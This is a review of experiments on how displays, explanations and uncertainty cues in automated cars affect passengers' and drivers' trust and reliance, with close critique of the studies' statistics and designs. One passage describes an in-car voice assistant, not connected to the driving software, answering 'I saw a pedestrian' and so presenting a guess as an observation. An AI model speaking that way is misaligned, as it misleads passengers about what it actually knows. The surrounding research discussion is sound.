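The best-known experiment on giving drivers reasons is by Koo and colleagues (2015). Drivers in a simulator with automatic braking heard a message just before the car acted. Some heard a "how" message describing the action, such as "The car is braking", some heard a "why" message giving the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and some heard both. According to the summary in *Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), "how" messages alone led to poor driving, drivers preferred "why" messages, and the combination produced the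 safest driving but also more negative feelings.

Later papers, including those by Colley and colleagues and Jansen and colleagues, often cite the experiment as evidence that "why" messages produce the most trust. Jansen and colleagues also credit "why" alone with the greatest safety, which the other two summaries attribute to the combination. This difference matters a good deal for a driver who still has to act. The message that made people feel best did not make them drive most safely, so a designer who chose by trust or preference would have picked a less safe message.

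A more recent study, *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025), also found that people trusted a car more when it gave reasons than when it only described what it was doing. Its 270 participants watched short simulated videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking hard. Each person saw one of these situations in three versions: with voice and text that gave only the car's status or decision, with a neutral reason added, and with the reason added in soothing language. Both kinds of reason increased trust. They also reduced perceived risk on a five-point scale, by 0.25 for the neutral reason and 0.34 for the soothing one, but the difference between the two was not significant. People's intention to use such a car did not change.

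The statistics in this experiment call for some caution because the reported degrees of freedom imply that the researchers treated the 810 sets of ratings as coming from 810 different people, when each participant supplied three. That mistake can make a result look more or less certain than it is. Participants also saw all three versions one after another, which made the differences easy to notice.

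Tanevska and colleagues, at Uppsala University, avoided that contrast by giving each of their 206 drivers only one interface. The sparse version showed navigation and speed, while the full version listed all the data the car was processing and its recommended action. The drivers looked at still images with a written story and said what they would do at each point. In the motorway story, another car cut in dangerously and the automated car braked. In the suburban story, the car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school appeared from behind some trees.

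The two groups started with similar trust. After the car cut in on the motorway, trust was higher with the full interface, and it stayed higher in the next scene. In the suburb, the full interface made a difference only when the car slowed down inexplicably. The effects were small, with rank-biserial correlations of about 0.2. This means if you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the full interface would have the higher trust score about 20 percentage points more often than the lower score.

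The interface barely affected how much control people would give the car, with a significant difference in only one of the six scenes, the unexplained slowing. The driving situation affected both trust and control more than the interface did. This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, since a driver can trust a car more when it explains its actions and still want her hands on the wheel when another vehicle cuts in.

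The full interface mixed status, surroundings, traffic rules and recommendations, so this experiment can't show that the reasons caused the effect. It's plausible that they did, because the information helped most when the car's behaviour was puzzling. But better understanding doesn't always increase trust. Jansen and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Omeiza and colleagues in which causal explanations helped people predict the car's actions without directly increasing their trust.

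How the reason is framed also affects people's opinion of it. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain a vehicle's behaviour in 14 driving scenarios, then had 382 others judge the explanations. For the car that slows for the woman near the kerb, the main types would look like this:

- Purpose: "It slowed down to let her cross."
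- Mechanism: "It slowed down because its sensors detected her near the kerb."
- Counterfactual: "If she had been walking away from the road, it would have kept its speed."

People rated explanations that gave a purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to be about purpose, the better and more trustworthy they thought it was. They also referred to the mental states of automated vehicles as readily as to those of human drivers. In earlier experiments, counterfactual explanations had done better, but the systems were much simpler, such as an algorithm that decides whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat something as complex as a self-driving car more like an agent with goals than they do these simpler systems.

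These ratings measured what people thought of the explanations, not how much they trusted the car. An explanation that states a purpose, such as wanting to let someone cross, can be satisfying even if nothing in the car's software corresponds to that purpose. A designer who picks the best-liked wording therefore still has to check that it correctly describes what made the car brake.

### When to explain, and how much

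People seem to benefit more from hearing about an action before it happens. Jin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Du and colleagues in which explanations given beforehand reduced anxiety and increased trust more than explanations given afterwards. This makes sense, because an explanation given after hard braking comes when the passenger has already been frightened.

It is less clear whether people need more explanation in dangerous situations. Ha and colleagues (2020) compared no explanation, a simple one, and one that linked the car's action to its cause, such as stopping for a pedestrian who had suddenly appeared. In low-risk situations, the causal explanation produced the most trust and no explanation the least. In high-risk situations, the order reversed, possibly because the explanation drew attention to how close the danger had been.

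Two of the experiments already described don't fit that pattern. In the Uppsala experiment, more information helped after a dangerous merge. Jin and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with what the car told them during emergency braking than during ordinary following, and that giving reasons affected trust about equally in every situation. All of these participants were safe at a screen or in a simulator, so they had to imagine the "high risk", and different scenarios may have conveyed it differently.

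Showing explanations only at certain times can also limit the total amount of information. Kim and colleagues compared explanations that were always visible with ones that appeared only in risky traffic. They concluded that estimates of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show explanations, particularly for passengers who feel overwhelmed. Kim's group has since assembled a dataset, *TimelyTale*, on when passengers want explanations. According to Colley and colleagues, Wintersberger and colleagues conducted 56 interviews about automated journeys. The interviews suggest that people want less feedback about a situation when they trust the car in it.

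More information can be worth the effort of reading it, at least for passengers. Tanevska and colleagues describe a virtual-reality study in which showing a complete picture of the surroundings increased mental load but made the ride less stressful. Afterwards, people who had seen the more informative interface were more willing to try a real automated vehicle.

The effort of taking in information may be dangerous for a driver on standby. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study of 39 people at the level of automation where the driver must be ready to take over. Drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their responses to hazards. A driver about to take over might need the extra second spent reading the screen, while a passenger would lose nothing by it.

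In *Transparency in highly automated shuttles* (2025), the German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied how to inform passengers when a driverless shuttle stops and waits for a remote operator. Showing what the vehicle detects and explaining why it acts improved passengers' understanding and trust without making the display harder to use. DLR also found signs that too much transparency could overload people, so it recommends varying the amount with the situation and the user, a reasonable compromise for shared vehicles.

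A single session may also be a poor measure of how much information people can handle. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people watch drives with overlays of detected objects and pedestrians' intentions every morning and evening for three days. Trust and perceived safety rose over that time. The experiment did not compare the overlays with a blank windscreen, so the rise may have come from people getting used to the task or the car. Even so, an overlay that is confusing at first may be much less confusing by the sixth drive.

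### The same content in a different form

The form of a display can influence trust separately from the information it presents. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of presenting critical situations, including augmented reality, a head-up display and bands of light, in a virtual-reality study with 20 people. All of them increased trust compared with no visualisation, but hardly any of the differences between them were significant. With so few people, the study could have missed moderate differences. Still, the result suggests that designers need to justify the cost of an elaborate augmented-reality windscreen over something much simpler.

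Giving the car a human-like face or voice is especially popular, but on average it doesn't increase trust. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust*, a meta-analysis of 66 articles with 5,903 participants, found an overall effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant. Human-like sounds, such as a voice, raised trust by 0.30 standard deviations, while human-like visual features lowered it by 0.48.

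The two figures come from different experiments, so the split doesn't prove that voices are better than faces. A voice also usually conveys information, so if an experiment compares a talking car with a silent one, the extra trust may come from the words. An animated face can take up screen space without telling the passenger anything about the road. Häuslschmid's results fit this reading. The chauffeur did not differ significantly from the ordinary indicators, while the miniature world, which showed the traffic, raised trust.

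Jin's soothing explanations come closer to isolating the effect of form, because they gave the same reasons as the neutral ones. The soothing language improved emotional experience by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. That improvement might be a good reason to use soothing language in a taxi, but the language gives passengers no better grounds for trusting the car.

A talking assistant can also mislead people about what it knows. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) points out that such assistants are usually separate from the software that drives the car, and distinguishes three arrangements. An assistant may only observe the car's behaviour, as another passenger would. It may receive some explanations from the driving system, such as a map of the parts of the scene that influenced a decision. Or it may be part of the driving system, which would give it better access but could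 also let a passenger's complaints about cautious driving make the car more aggressive.

Suppose a passenger asks why the car braked, and an assistant of the first type answers, "I saw a pedestrian." The answer may be right, but it is a guess presented as an observation. The passenger may reasonably conclude that the driving system detected the pedestrian, which the assistant cannot verify. Passengers could easily make this mistake with a robotaxi assistant that can also pull the car over on request, as Waymo's is due to do, whatever its actual connection to the driving software.

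Hardin's paper argues for research but reports no experiment. It cites one discouraging result from other researchers, who found that trust did not change significantly when the driving system and the entertainment system had separate assistants. Hardin proposes telling some participants how closely the assistant is connected to the driving system and measuring their trust before and after. If people trust the car because they think they are talking to the system that drives it, their trust should fall when they learn otherwise.

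### Does any ranking hold?

It's tempting to line up the effects and declare the largest one the winner. But the experiments compared different things, for people in different roles, on different scales:

| Experiment | Role and setting | Comparison | Trust scale | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues, 2022 | Passenger, online video | Planned path against no path | 1 to 5 | Down 0.43 points |
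| Colley and colleagues, 2023 | Passenger, online video | Planned path against no path | 1 to 5 | Up 0.30 points |
| Jin and colleagues | Viewer of simulated drives | Reasons against status only | 1 to 5, different items | Up |
| Tanevska and colleagues | Driver, still images | Full data against navigation and speed | −2 to 4 | Slightly up, mainly after surprises |

The choice of baseline alone can reverse a ranking of which information raises trust most. Suppose that having any display adds 0.4 points of trust, showing detected objects adds another 0.1, and giving reasons adds another 0.3. An experiment comparing detected objects with a blank screen would find a gain of 0.5, while one comparing reasons with a status display would find a gain of 0.3. Detected objects would appear to matter more, even though reasons add three times as much trust.

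The "no path" groups also did not all see the same display. In the 2022 experiment, three of the four groups without a planned path saw some other overlay, as did one of the two in the 2023 experiment.

Better baselines and a common scale would help, but they wouldn't remove the disagreement. The two experiments on the planned path used the same trust questions, similar videos and much the same instructions, but their results still went in opposite directions. This suggests that the effect of a kind of information depends on the traffic and on how the designer draws it. If so, there may be no universal ranking of information by its effect on trust.

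A narrower claim is better supported, that information helps most when it answers a question the person has. Drivers in the Uppsala experiment gained little from a long list of data while everything was normal, and more when the car slowed down without an obvious cause. The main evidence against extending this claim to every surprise is Ha and colleagues' finding that explanations backfired in high-risk situations.

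The size of a display's effect on trust is also a poor basis for choosing what to show. If the aim is calibration, outlines around detected cyclists may be better than a friendly voice, even if the voice raises trust more in an experiment, because only the outlines change when the car fails to detect a cyclist.

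## What happens to trust when a display shows errors or uncertainty?

A display calibrates trust only if people trust the car less when it becomes less capable. Some displays seem to achieve this. In one simulator experiment, drivers who could see how uncertain the automation was adjusted their attention accordingly and took over more safely. But explanations that exposed mistakes made passengers anxious in a car that was driving perfectly well. In another experiment, seeing more of a machine's reasoning helped people accept its good advice but not reject its bad advice.

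### How to test for calibration

The minimum test needs two levels of capability and a comparison without the display. Take again the car that drives well in clear weather and poorly in fog, and suppose people rate their trust in it from 1 to 7:

| | Clear weather | Fog | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| With the display | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Resolution is how precisely trust follows capability. The display's effect on resolution is the difference between the two falls in trust: (6 − 3) − (5 − 5) = 3 points.

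Average trust would be misleading here. If fog covers a tenth of the route, average trust with the display is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7, which is higher than without the display. If fog covers half the route, the average is 4.5, which is lower. A researcher who recorded only averages would conclude that the display builds trust on the first route and damages it on the second.

A fall from 6 to 3 could still be too large or too small, so it also helps to measure how often people rely on the automation when it is right and how often they refuse to when it is wrong. A display that improves only the first rate makes people more willing to use the automation when it is right but no better at catching its failures. The automation in the EMMI simulator made no errors, so neither kind of test was possible.

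### Passengers who hear about harmless mistakes

In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three rides of about four minutes each through a simulated city in a Level 4 car. A voice announced what the car had detected and gave reasons for the car's actions. The order of the rides varied from person to person.

On two of the rides, the explanations were specific, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". One ride had a perception error rate of 5%, which made a single explanation wrong, for example by calling a car a van. The other had an error rate of 50%, with explanations that called pedestrians cyclists or said the car was moving off because the traffic light was "switched off" when it was green.

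On the third ride, vague wording concealed any errors. The voice called every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle".

| | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that were wrong | Hidden by the wording | 1 of 22 | 12 of 24 |
| Perceived safety, 1 to 7 | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety, 1 to 7 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
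| Feeling of wanting to take over, 1 to 7 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses for feeling unsafe, anxious or confused | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt significantly less safe on the ride with 50% errors than on the ride with 5% errors, and they were more anxious than on either the 5% ride or the vague ride. They wanted to take over significantly more than on the vague ride, but not more than on the 5% ride.

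Omeiza and colleagues call this the transparency paradox, meaning that openness is desirable but beyond some point makes people more anxious. However, the ride with specific explanations and one mistake caused no more anxiety than the ride with vague explanations, so people seem to have minded the mistakes rather than the detail.

The vague wording did not make people feel safer than the specific wording with few errors. According to the 2024 abstract, the specific wording made people feel safer, but the difference was only 0.04 points. The abstract of the journal version, *A transparency paradox?* (2025), omits that claim.

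It is debatable whether the fall in perceived safety was good calibration, because the extra anxiety was needless judged by the car's driving. On all three rides, the car obeyed the traffic rules and hit nothing, and the researchers made sure that the perception errors never affected how it drove.

However, it was reasonable given what the passengers had heard. A car that moves off because it has mistaken a green light for a dead one has done the right thing for the wrong reason. It might also move off at a junction where the lights really had failed, and four minutes without an accident is only weak evidence that it wouldn't.

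These two judgements concern different abilities. A passenger could stop trusting the car to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian but still trust it to brake for both. Lee and See call this kind of distinction specificity. One participant reported slight anxiety about the false explanations but added, "nevertheless, I felt safe in the vehicle". Participants did not rate the car's perception and driving separately, and the experiment measured feelings related to trust rather than trust itself or its calibration.

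On the vague ride, one participant wrote that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, because the explanations were correct. They were correct mainly because they gave so little detail, so they would have been falsely reassuring if the car had been making many mistakes. The researchers did not define an error rate for that ride, so nobody can tell how safe its passengers should have felt. A fourth ride, with vague wording and a known error rate of 50%, would have shown how much alarm the wording prevents.

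Perhaps a designer should hide some mistakes and show others. Whether the vehicle ahead is a van or a bus rarely matters to a passenger, so the display can honestly label it "vehicle". But labelling a traffic light "traffic sign" hides its colour, which matters a great deal.

### Symbols and bars for uncertainty

Passengers notice a mistake by comparing the display with what they see outside the car. An uncertainty display instead warns people that the car may be about to make a mistake. Two experiments from 2013 are often cited as showing that such warnings have opposite effects on trust.

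In the first study, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, 2013) had people do other tasks in a highly automated simulated car that they still had to help drive safely. Only some of them saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues describe the symbol in *Automation Transparency* as a schematic face with an uncertain expression.

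When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is the time left before a crash if speed and direction stay the same. They were also more aware that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more.

In the second experiment, Helldin and colleagues showed the level of uncertainty with seven bars in the instrument cluster. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars could look away from the road and do other tasks for longer than those who didn't, but still took over faster. Jansen and colleagues report that the bars reduced trust, possibly because they didn't show what was causing the uncertainty. They also describe a 2022 study by Peintner and colleagues in which both bars and percentages lowered trust.

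Drivers with the face had more time to spare when the automation failed, and drivers with the bars took over sooner, so the behavioural results agree even though the trust ratings conflict. As the fog example shows, a working display can raise or lower average trust, depending on how often the automation is uncertain and how much people trusted it beforehand. This may not fully explain the conflict, since the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the symbol was a face, and Kunze and colleagues consider human-like features a suitable way to increase trust, although the evidence for this is mixed.

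Drivers who saw the bars reported less trust but relied on the automation more, looking away for longer. This makes sense if they expected the bars to show them when to look up. Similarly, a driver who saw the face could reasonably trust the car more *because* she knew it was fallible, if she also believed it would warn her. She would be trusting the automation and the warning together, and her trust would be misplaced whenever the automation failed without a warning.

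Beller and colleagues varied both the automation's reliability and the display, so their experiment partly tested calibration. The longer time to collision is good evidence that people handled failures better. But the higher trust ratings alone are not evidence of calibration, because they don't show whether trust fell when reliability did.

Kunze and colleagues came closest to the full test. They had 34 people ride in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while searching for targets on a tablet. The fog had four levels, with visibility from about 1,000 metres down to about 90. Fog scatters the laser pulses that some cars use to detect objects, and novices can easily see why it would cause trouble. One group also saw a stylised heartbeat in the instrument cluster, which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. The heartbeat followed the fog exactly, so there were no false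 alarms, though these might be a concern late in the design of such a display.

 The car asked for a takeover only once, 7 seconds before a collision.

Drivers with the heartbeat display calibrated their trust better and took over more safely. They also adjusted where they looked according to the level of uncertainty. But the display increased their workload and made them worse at the tablet task. This is a drawback at Level 3, where the main benefit of the automation is being free to do something else.

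Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen, so the heartbeat partly repeated what they already knew. A display would be more valuable if it revealed problems that people can't see, such as a dirty sensor, but the car would then have to estimate its own uncertainty. If the car fails to detect a stationary lorry, it may also fail to register any uncertainty, and the heartbeat would still indicate that uncertainty was low.

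### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

The clearest measurements of correct and incorrect reliance come from outside driving. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. An automated adviser that was right 75% of the time recommended one, but the students could pick the other. Each student made 200 decisions, half with low transparency and half with high.

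With high transparency, bar charts showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If it had left out rain, the chart had no rain symbol. Students could catch the mistake by comparing the chart with the map, much as a passenger might notice that a cyclist outside is missing from the car's screen.

Higher transparency raised students' acceptance of correct advice from about 86% to 91%, but hardly changed their rejection of wrong advice (72% and 73%). So they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even when the charts showed what had gone wrong.

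The researchers summarised accuracy with a standard measure of how well people tell two cases apart:

*d′* = *z*(correct advice accepted) − *z*(wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores 0. Average *d′* rose from 1.81 to 2.15, so reliance became more accurate, and trust rose slightly. But the improvement in reliance came almost entirely from people accepting right advice more often. That would suit a hesitant robotaxi passenger better than a Level 2 driver, who has to catch the system's mistakes.

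About half the students also saw how confident the adviser was in each recommendation. They knew that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and the labels were accurate. Overall, these students did no better than those without the labels, although they clearly used them:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |

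The labels made students more sceptical at one level of confidence and less sceptical at the other, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Students were also worst at rejecting wrong advice when the adviser was highly confident. A confidence display may therefore make people less likely to catch the mistakes a machine makes with high confidence.

The labels didn't help partly because even "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time, so a student who knew nothing else should still have accepted it. The label could only be a reason to check more carefully. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, described by Tatasciore and colleagues, low-confidence advice to pilots about ice on the aircraft was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. Confidence information made the pilots less likely to follow bad advice, but some rejected all low-confidence advice,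 including the advice that was right.

A driver faces a different choice, since she can look up from her phone without rejecting anything. Looking up takes little effort and could prevent a crash, so even a small drop in the car's confidence could justify it. Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest that confidence information may be more useful to people when a second task competes for their attention. Their students had no second task, but the drivers who saw the face and the heartbeat did, which could explain why uncertainty displays helped in the driving simulators but not in this study.

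### Explanations that are themselves wrong

A persuasive explanation could also make people trust a system that gives them false information. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) tested this with 30 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. A small robot told them about events ahead and asked them to take over. Its information was fully accurate for half the drivers and 67% accurate for the other half. The robot always gave its reasons on the first drive, but on the second it gave them only if the driver asked.

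When the robot always gave its reasons, drivers agreed to take over about equally often whether it was accurate or not. When they had to ask for reasons, drivers with the inaccurate robot agreed less often than those with the accurate one. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations kept drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's reliability.

The evidence for this is weak. Drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests in the whole experiment, so the result depends on very few decisions. Everyone also received the full explanations first, so drivers with the inaccurate robot had more time to become suspicious by the second drive. Questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly with the robot's accuracy or the type of explanation.

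Agreeing to take over is also an odd sign of overtrust, because a driver may do so out of trust in the robot's warning or distrust of the car, and taking over is usually the safe choice either way. Response times are easier to interpret. Drivers took 2.45 seconds to respond to the inaccurate robot and 1.54 seconds to respond to the accurate one, presumably because they stopped to check what the inaccurate robot had told them. Checking an unreliable source is sensible, but nearly a second is a long delay when a hazard is close, since a car at 100 km/h covers about 25 metres in that time.

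### After a malfunction

Trust falls after a malfunction, but it can recover within minutes. In two simulator experiments, with 31 and 47 people, German researchers repeatedly measured drivers' trust in a highly automated car that could overtake by itself. Partway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for some drivers. It warned them, slowed down and stopped safely at the side of the road.

In the second experiment, some drivers had received an explanation beforehand. The researchers told them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they practised with a malfunction and a safe stop. The others knew only that the car had a safe mode. These are the average trust ratings, from 1 to 7, of the drivers who experienced the malfunction:

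| | Before | Just after | One overtaking manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, no explanation beforehand | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, explanation beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust dipped significantly in the two groups that received no explanation, but not in the group that received one. Learning about possible malfunctions also didn't significantly lower people's trust before the main drive. This should reassure carmakers that worry about scaring customers by describing malfunctions in the manual. But the two groups in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested each group's dip separately, so a significant dip in one and not in the other doesn't prove that the explanation made the difference.

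Practice alone probably isn't enough to prevent the dip in trust. Drivers in the first experiment had also practised with a malfunction, without learning the reason for it, and their trust still fell.

It is less clear whether trust should have stayed steady. If the explanation had already led people to expect an occasional safe stop, one such stop gave them little reason to change their minds. But their trust had not fallen when they heard the explanation either, so they never lowered it to account for the car's weakness. An explanation that keeps trust from falling after bad news does not clearly improve calibration.

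The quick recovery of trust raises a similar doubt. By the end of the main drive in the first experiment, people who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much as people who had not. Someone who only counted successes and failures would have remained a little more cautious. But the people who experienced the malfunction had also learned that the car could fail without hurting anyone, which is a good reason to trust it. These experiments show that trust responds to failures, which is part of calibration, but they measured only attitudes, not whether drivers watched the road more closely afterwards.

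Drivers also trusted the car less after it asked them to take over. In the first experiment, trust recovered after the first request but not after a second one later in the drive. A Level 3 system is supposed to request a takeover when it reaches the limit of what it can handle. If drivers trust a car less for doing this, carmakers have some incentive to delay these requests or make them rarer, which could be dangerous.

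### Getting used to visible mistakes

Trust can rise even while people keep seeing mistakes. In the three-day study by Jansen and colleagues, the overlays came from real image-recognition software and included its errors, yet average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, on a five-point scale. Of the 25 people who left comments, 10 complained about incorrect or unstable overlays. One pointed out that the software had marked a statue as a person, and another that it had missed several people at a bus stop.

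Jansen and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure brought people's expectations closer to what the car could do. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured trust without determining how much trust the software deserved. Trust rose even though the software was the same on all three days. The rise could mean that nervous people were learning that the car drove well despite its untidy overlays, but it could equally mean that people were getting used to errors that should have worried them.

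The evening drives are weak evidence for the second possibility. Some participants complained that the software performed worse after dark, when it mistook lights for traffic signs. Yet average trust was higher in the evening (3.73) than in the morning (3.69). The difference is tiny, and familiarity could explain it, since each evening drive came after a morning one. Everyone watched the same six videos, so counting the software's mistakes in each would show whether trust varied with the number of mistakes.

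## Does the same information help everyone equally?

Displays seem to help nervous passengers more than confident ones, at least in how safe and comfortable they feel. It is much less clear whether the two groups need different displays. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, the same displays raised trust in both groups, and both groups preferred the display that showed less information.

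People start with different levels of trust. The EMMI team assumed that trust depends on the person, the system and the situation. When Oetermann and colleagues asked 12 people about worrying moments as passengers in buses, taxis and private cars, three could not name any. But these differences alone do not justify showing people different information.

### Predictors and moderators

A predictor of trust is a characteristic that goes with higher or lower trust, whatever the display. A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size or direction of a display's effect. These invented averages show why the distinction matters. They are ratings of comfort from 1 to 7, where higher is simply better, which isn't true of trust:

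| | Nervous, brief display | Nervous, full display | Confident, brief display | Confident, full display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervousness only predicts comfort | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Nervousness changes the size of the effect | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Nervousness changes the direction of the effect | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

In the top row, confident passengers are two points more comfortable than nervous ones, but the full display adds half a point for both groups, so everyone should get it. In the middle row, the full display is still better for everyone, but confident passengers gain so little that a small drawback, such as distraction from a book, could outweigh the benefit. The two groups clearly need different displays only in the bottom row.

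Statisticians call the difference between the two groups' gains an interaction. In the bottom row it is (4.0 − 3.0) − (4.5 − 5.0) = 1.5 points, and in the top row it is zero. If the groups are the same size, average comfort in the bottom row rises from 4.0 to 4.25, so a researcher who looked only at averages would recommend the full display for everyone, including the people it makes less comfortable.

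*Creating inclusive mobility systems* (Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment with 799 German residents. In one part, some participants watched a three-minute simulated ride in a Level 5 car, while others saw only a still image of its interface. The ride raised trust by about 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. People with more education trusted such cars more, but education did not significantly change the gain from the ride. Lower trust among less educated people was therefore not enough evidence that they needed a special version of it.

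### Three rides with three displays

In a German driving-simulator experiment published in 2021, 50 people aged 20 to 38 sat in the passenger seat of a Level 4 car. None had experienced highly automated driving. Beforehand, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust an automated vehicle to drive safely. The researchers split them at the median, 65, into a lower-trust group of 24 and a higher-trust group of 26.

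Everyone took the same 7-kilometre ride through town and countryside three times, in an order that varied from person to person. Only the central screen changed:

- With no automation display, it showed just a speedometer.
- The permanent display showed the automation's status, the speed and speed limit, the distance to the destination, the detected road users, traffic lights and signs, and the next manoeuvre with a countdown. All of this stayed on the screen for the whole ride.
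- The context-adaptive display always showed the status, speeds and distance. It added the rest only in nine complex situations, such as junctions, from ten seconds before the car arrived until just after it had passed. Full detail was visible for 26% of the ride.

During each ride, people pressed a lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires, including three parts of Körber's trust scale.

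People reported a better ride and more trust with either display than with the speedometer alone, whichever group they belonged to. The p-values in the right-hand column are for the interaction, that is, for whether the effect of the displays differed between the two trust groups:

| Outcome | Effect of the displays | Interaction with trust group |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | < .001 | .042 |
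| Understanding of the car's behaviour | < .001 | .010 |
| Comfort | < .001 | .025 |
| Enjoyment | < .001 | .164 |
| Discomfort reported during the ride | .001 | .629 |
| Trust in the automation | .001 | .462 |
| Perceived competence and reliability | .004 | .412 |
| Perceived predictability | < .001 | .372 |

The higher-trust group felt safest and most comfortable with the context-adaptive display. The lower-trust group tended to feel safest and most comfortable with the permanent display, which also gave them the best understanding of what the car was doing. The higher-trust group understood the car about equally well with either display. The researchers concluded that more information is not better for everyone and that displays should adapt to the user.

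### Is less information better for confident passengers?

The interactions don't establish this, because the test compared all three rides at once. If both displays raised perceived safety from 50 to 70 in the lower-trust group and from 70 to 78 in the higher-trust group, the test could find an interaction even though neither display worked better than the other in either group. The actual results were similar. Both displays improved perceived safety and comfort considerably more in the lower-trust group, and the groups differed most when there was no display. This may be partly because people who already felt safe had less room to improve.

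To show that the groups need different displays, the researchers would have had to exclude the speedometer ride and test whether the better of the two remaining displays differed between groups. They reported no such test for safety, understanding or comfort. They did compare just the two displays on participants' ratings of the displays themselves, which covered six scales such as clarity and efficiency. Only attractiveness showed a significant interaction between display and trust group (p = .025). Both groups found the context-adaptive display more attractive, but the difference was larger in the higher-trust group, as in the middle row of the invented table.

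The number of tests also calls for caution. Counting those six scales, the researchers tested 14 interactions, and four had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce 0.7 on average, but that doesn't rule chance out, because the same 50 people supplied every rating. Someone who feels safe will usually say they feel comfortable too, so one unusual sample could produce several significant results together. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0036, and none of the four meets it, although that standard is strict when outcomes overlap this much. The pattern is worth testing in another experiment, but it is weak evidence for building two displays.

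The case for two displays is even weaker for trust itself. Trust was higher with the permanent display (p = .001) and the context-adaptive display (p = .039) than with no display. It did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = .659), even though the permanent display showed full detail for nearly four times as long.

The trust questionnaire also showed no sign that the displays brought the two groups closer together. In that respect, they resembled the display in the earlier example that added ten points to everyone's trust. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in how much the two groups' trust rose. With groups of 24 and 26, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average gains were at least about 0.8 standard deviations apart. The same chance of detecting a difference half as large would require about 100 people in each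 group.

The lever readings are a poor guide to differences between people. Discomfort peaked at junctions and around other road users and was close to zero elsewhere. At most of those peaks the two displays showed exactly the same thing, so the readings were unlikely to differ between them. The researchers also converted each person's readings into shares of that person's total over the three rides. Someone mildly uneasy and someone terrified would both average a third of their own total per ride. This conversion removed almost any difference in discomfort between the groups, so finding none is little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that initial trust did not affect discomfort. The interaction test is still usable, since nervous people could have had a larger share of their discomfort on the ride without a display.

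They also suggest that the lever and questionnaire results differ because people answering afterwards rely on memory and on attitudes they already had. If so, some of the apparent effect of initial trust may have arisen when people filled in the questionnaire rather than during the ride.

### Who was in the two groups?

Splitting people at the median grouped someone who scored 64 with someone who scored 10 rather than with someone who scored 66. The researchers acknowledge that the groups were somewhat artificial. The median was also well above the midpoint of the scale, so some "lower-trust" passengers may have been mildly trusting. Analysing the original scores would have used more of the information and might have shown roughly where the permanent display stops helping, if it does.

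The participants came from a university's volunteer list. Their average age was 26, and 35 of the 50 were women. People who are truly afraid of automated cars may not sign up to ride in one, even in a simulator. The researchers expect larger differences between groups in a more varied sample and on real roads, which is plausible, but their experiment can't test this.

The car also drove without errors, as in the EMMI simulator, so more trust was probably more accurate trust, especially among wary passengers. But the comfort ratings don't measure who most needs to see what the car has detected. Confident passengers were most comfortable when the screen was mostly bare, but they might also have the most to learn from seeing what the car has detected if it sometimes misses a cyclist.

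The researchers treated the lasting gap in trust between the groups as further support for adaptive displays. This confuses a predictor of trust with a moderator of the displays' effect on trust. If one group trusts the car less with every display, and also with no display, the gap can't be used to decide which display either group should have.

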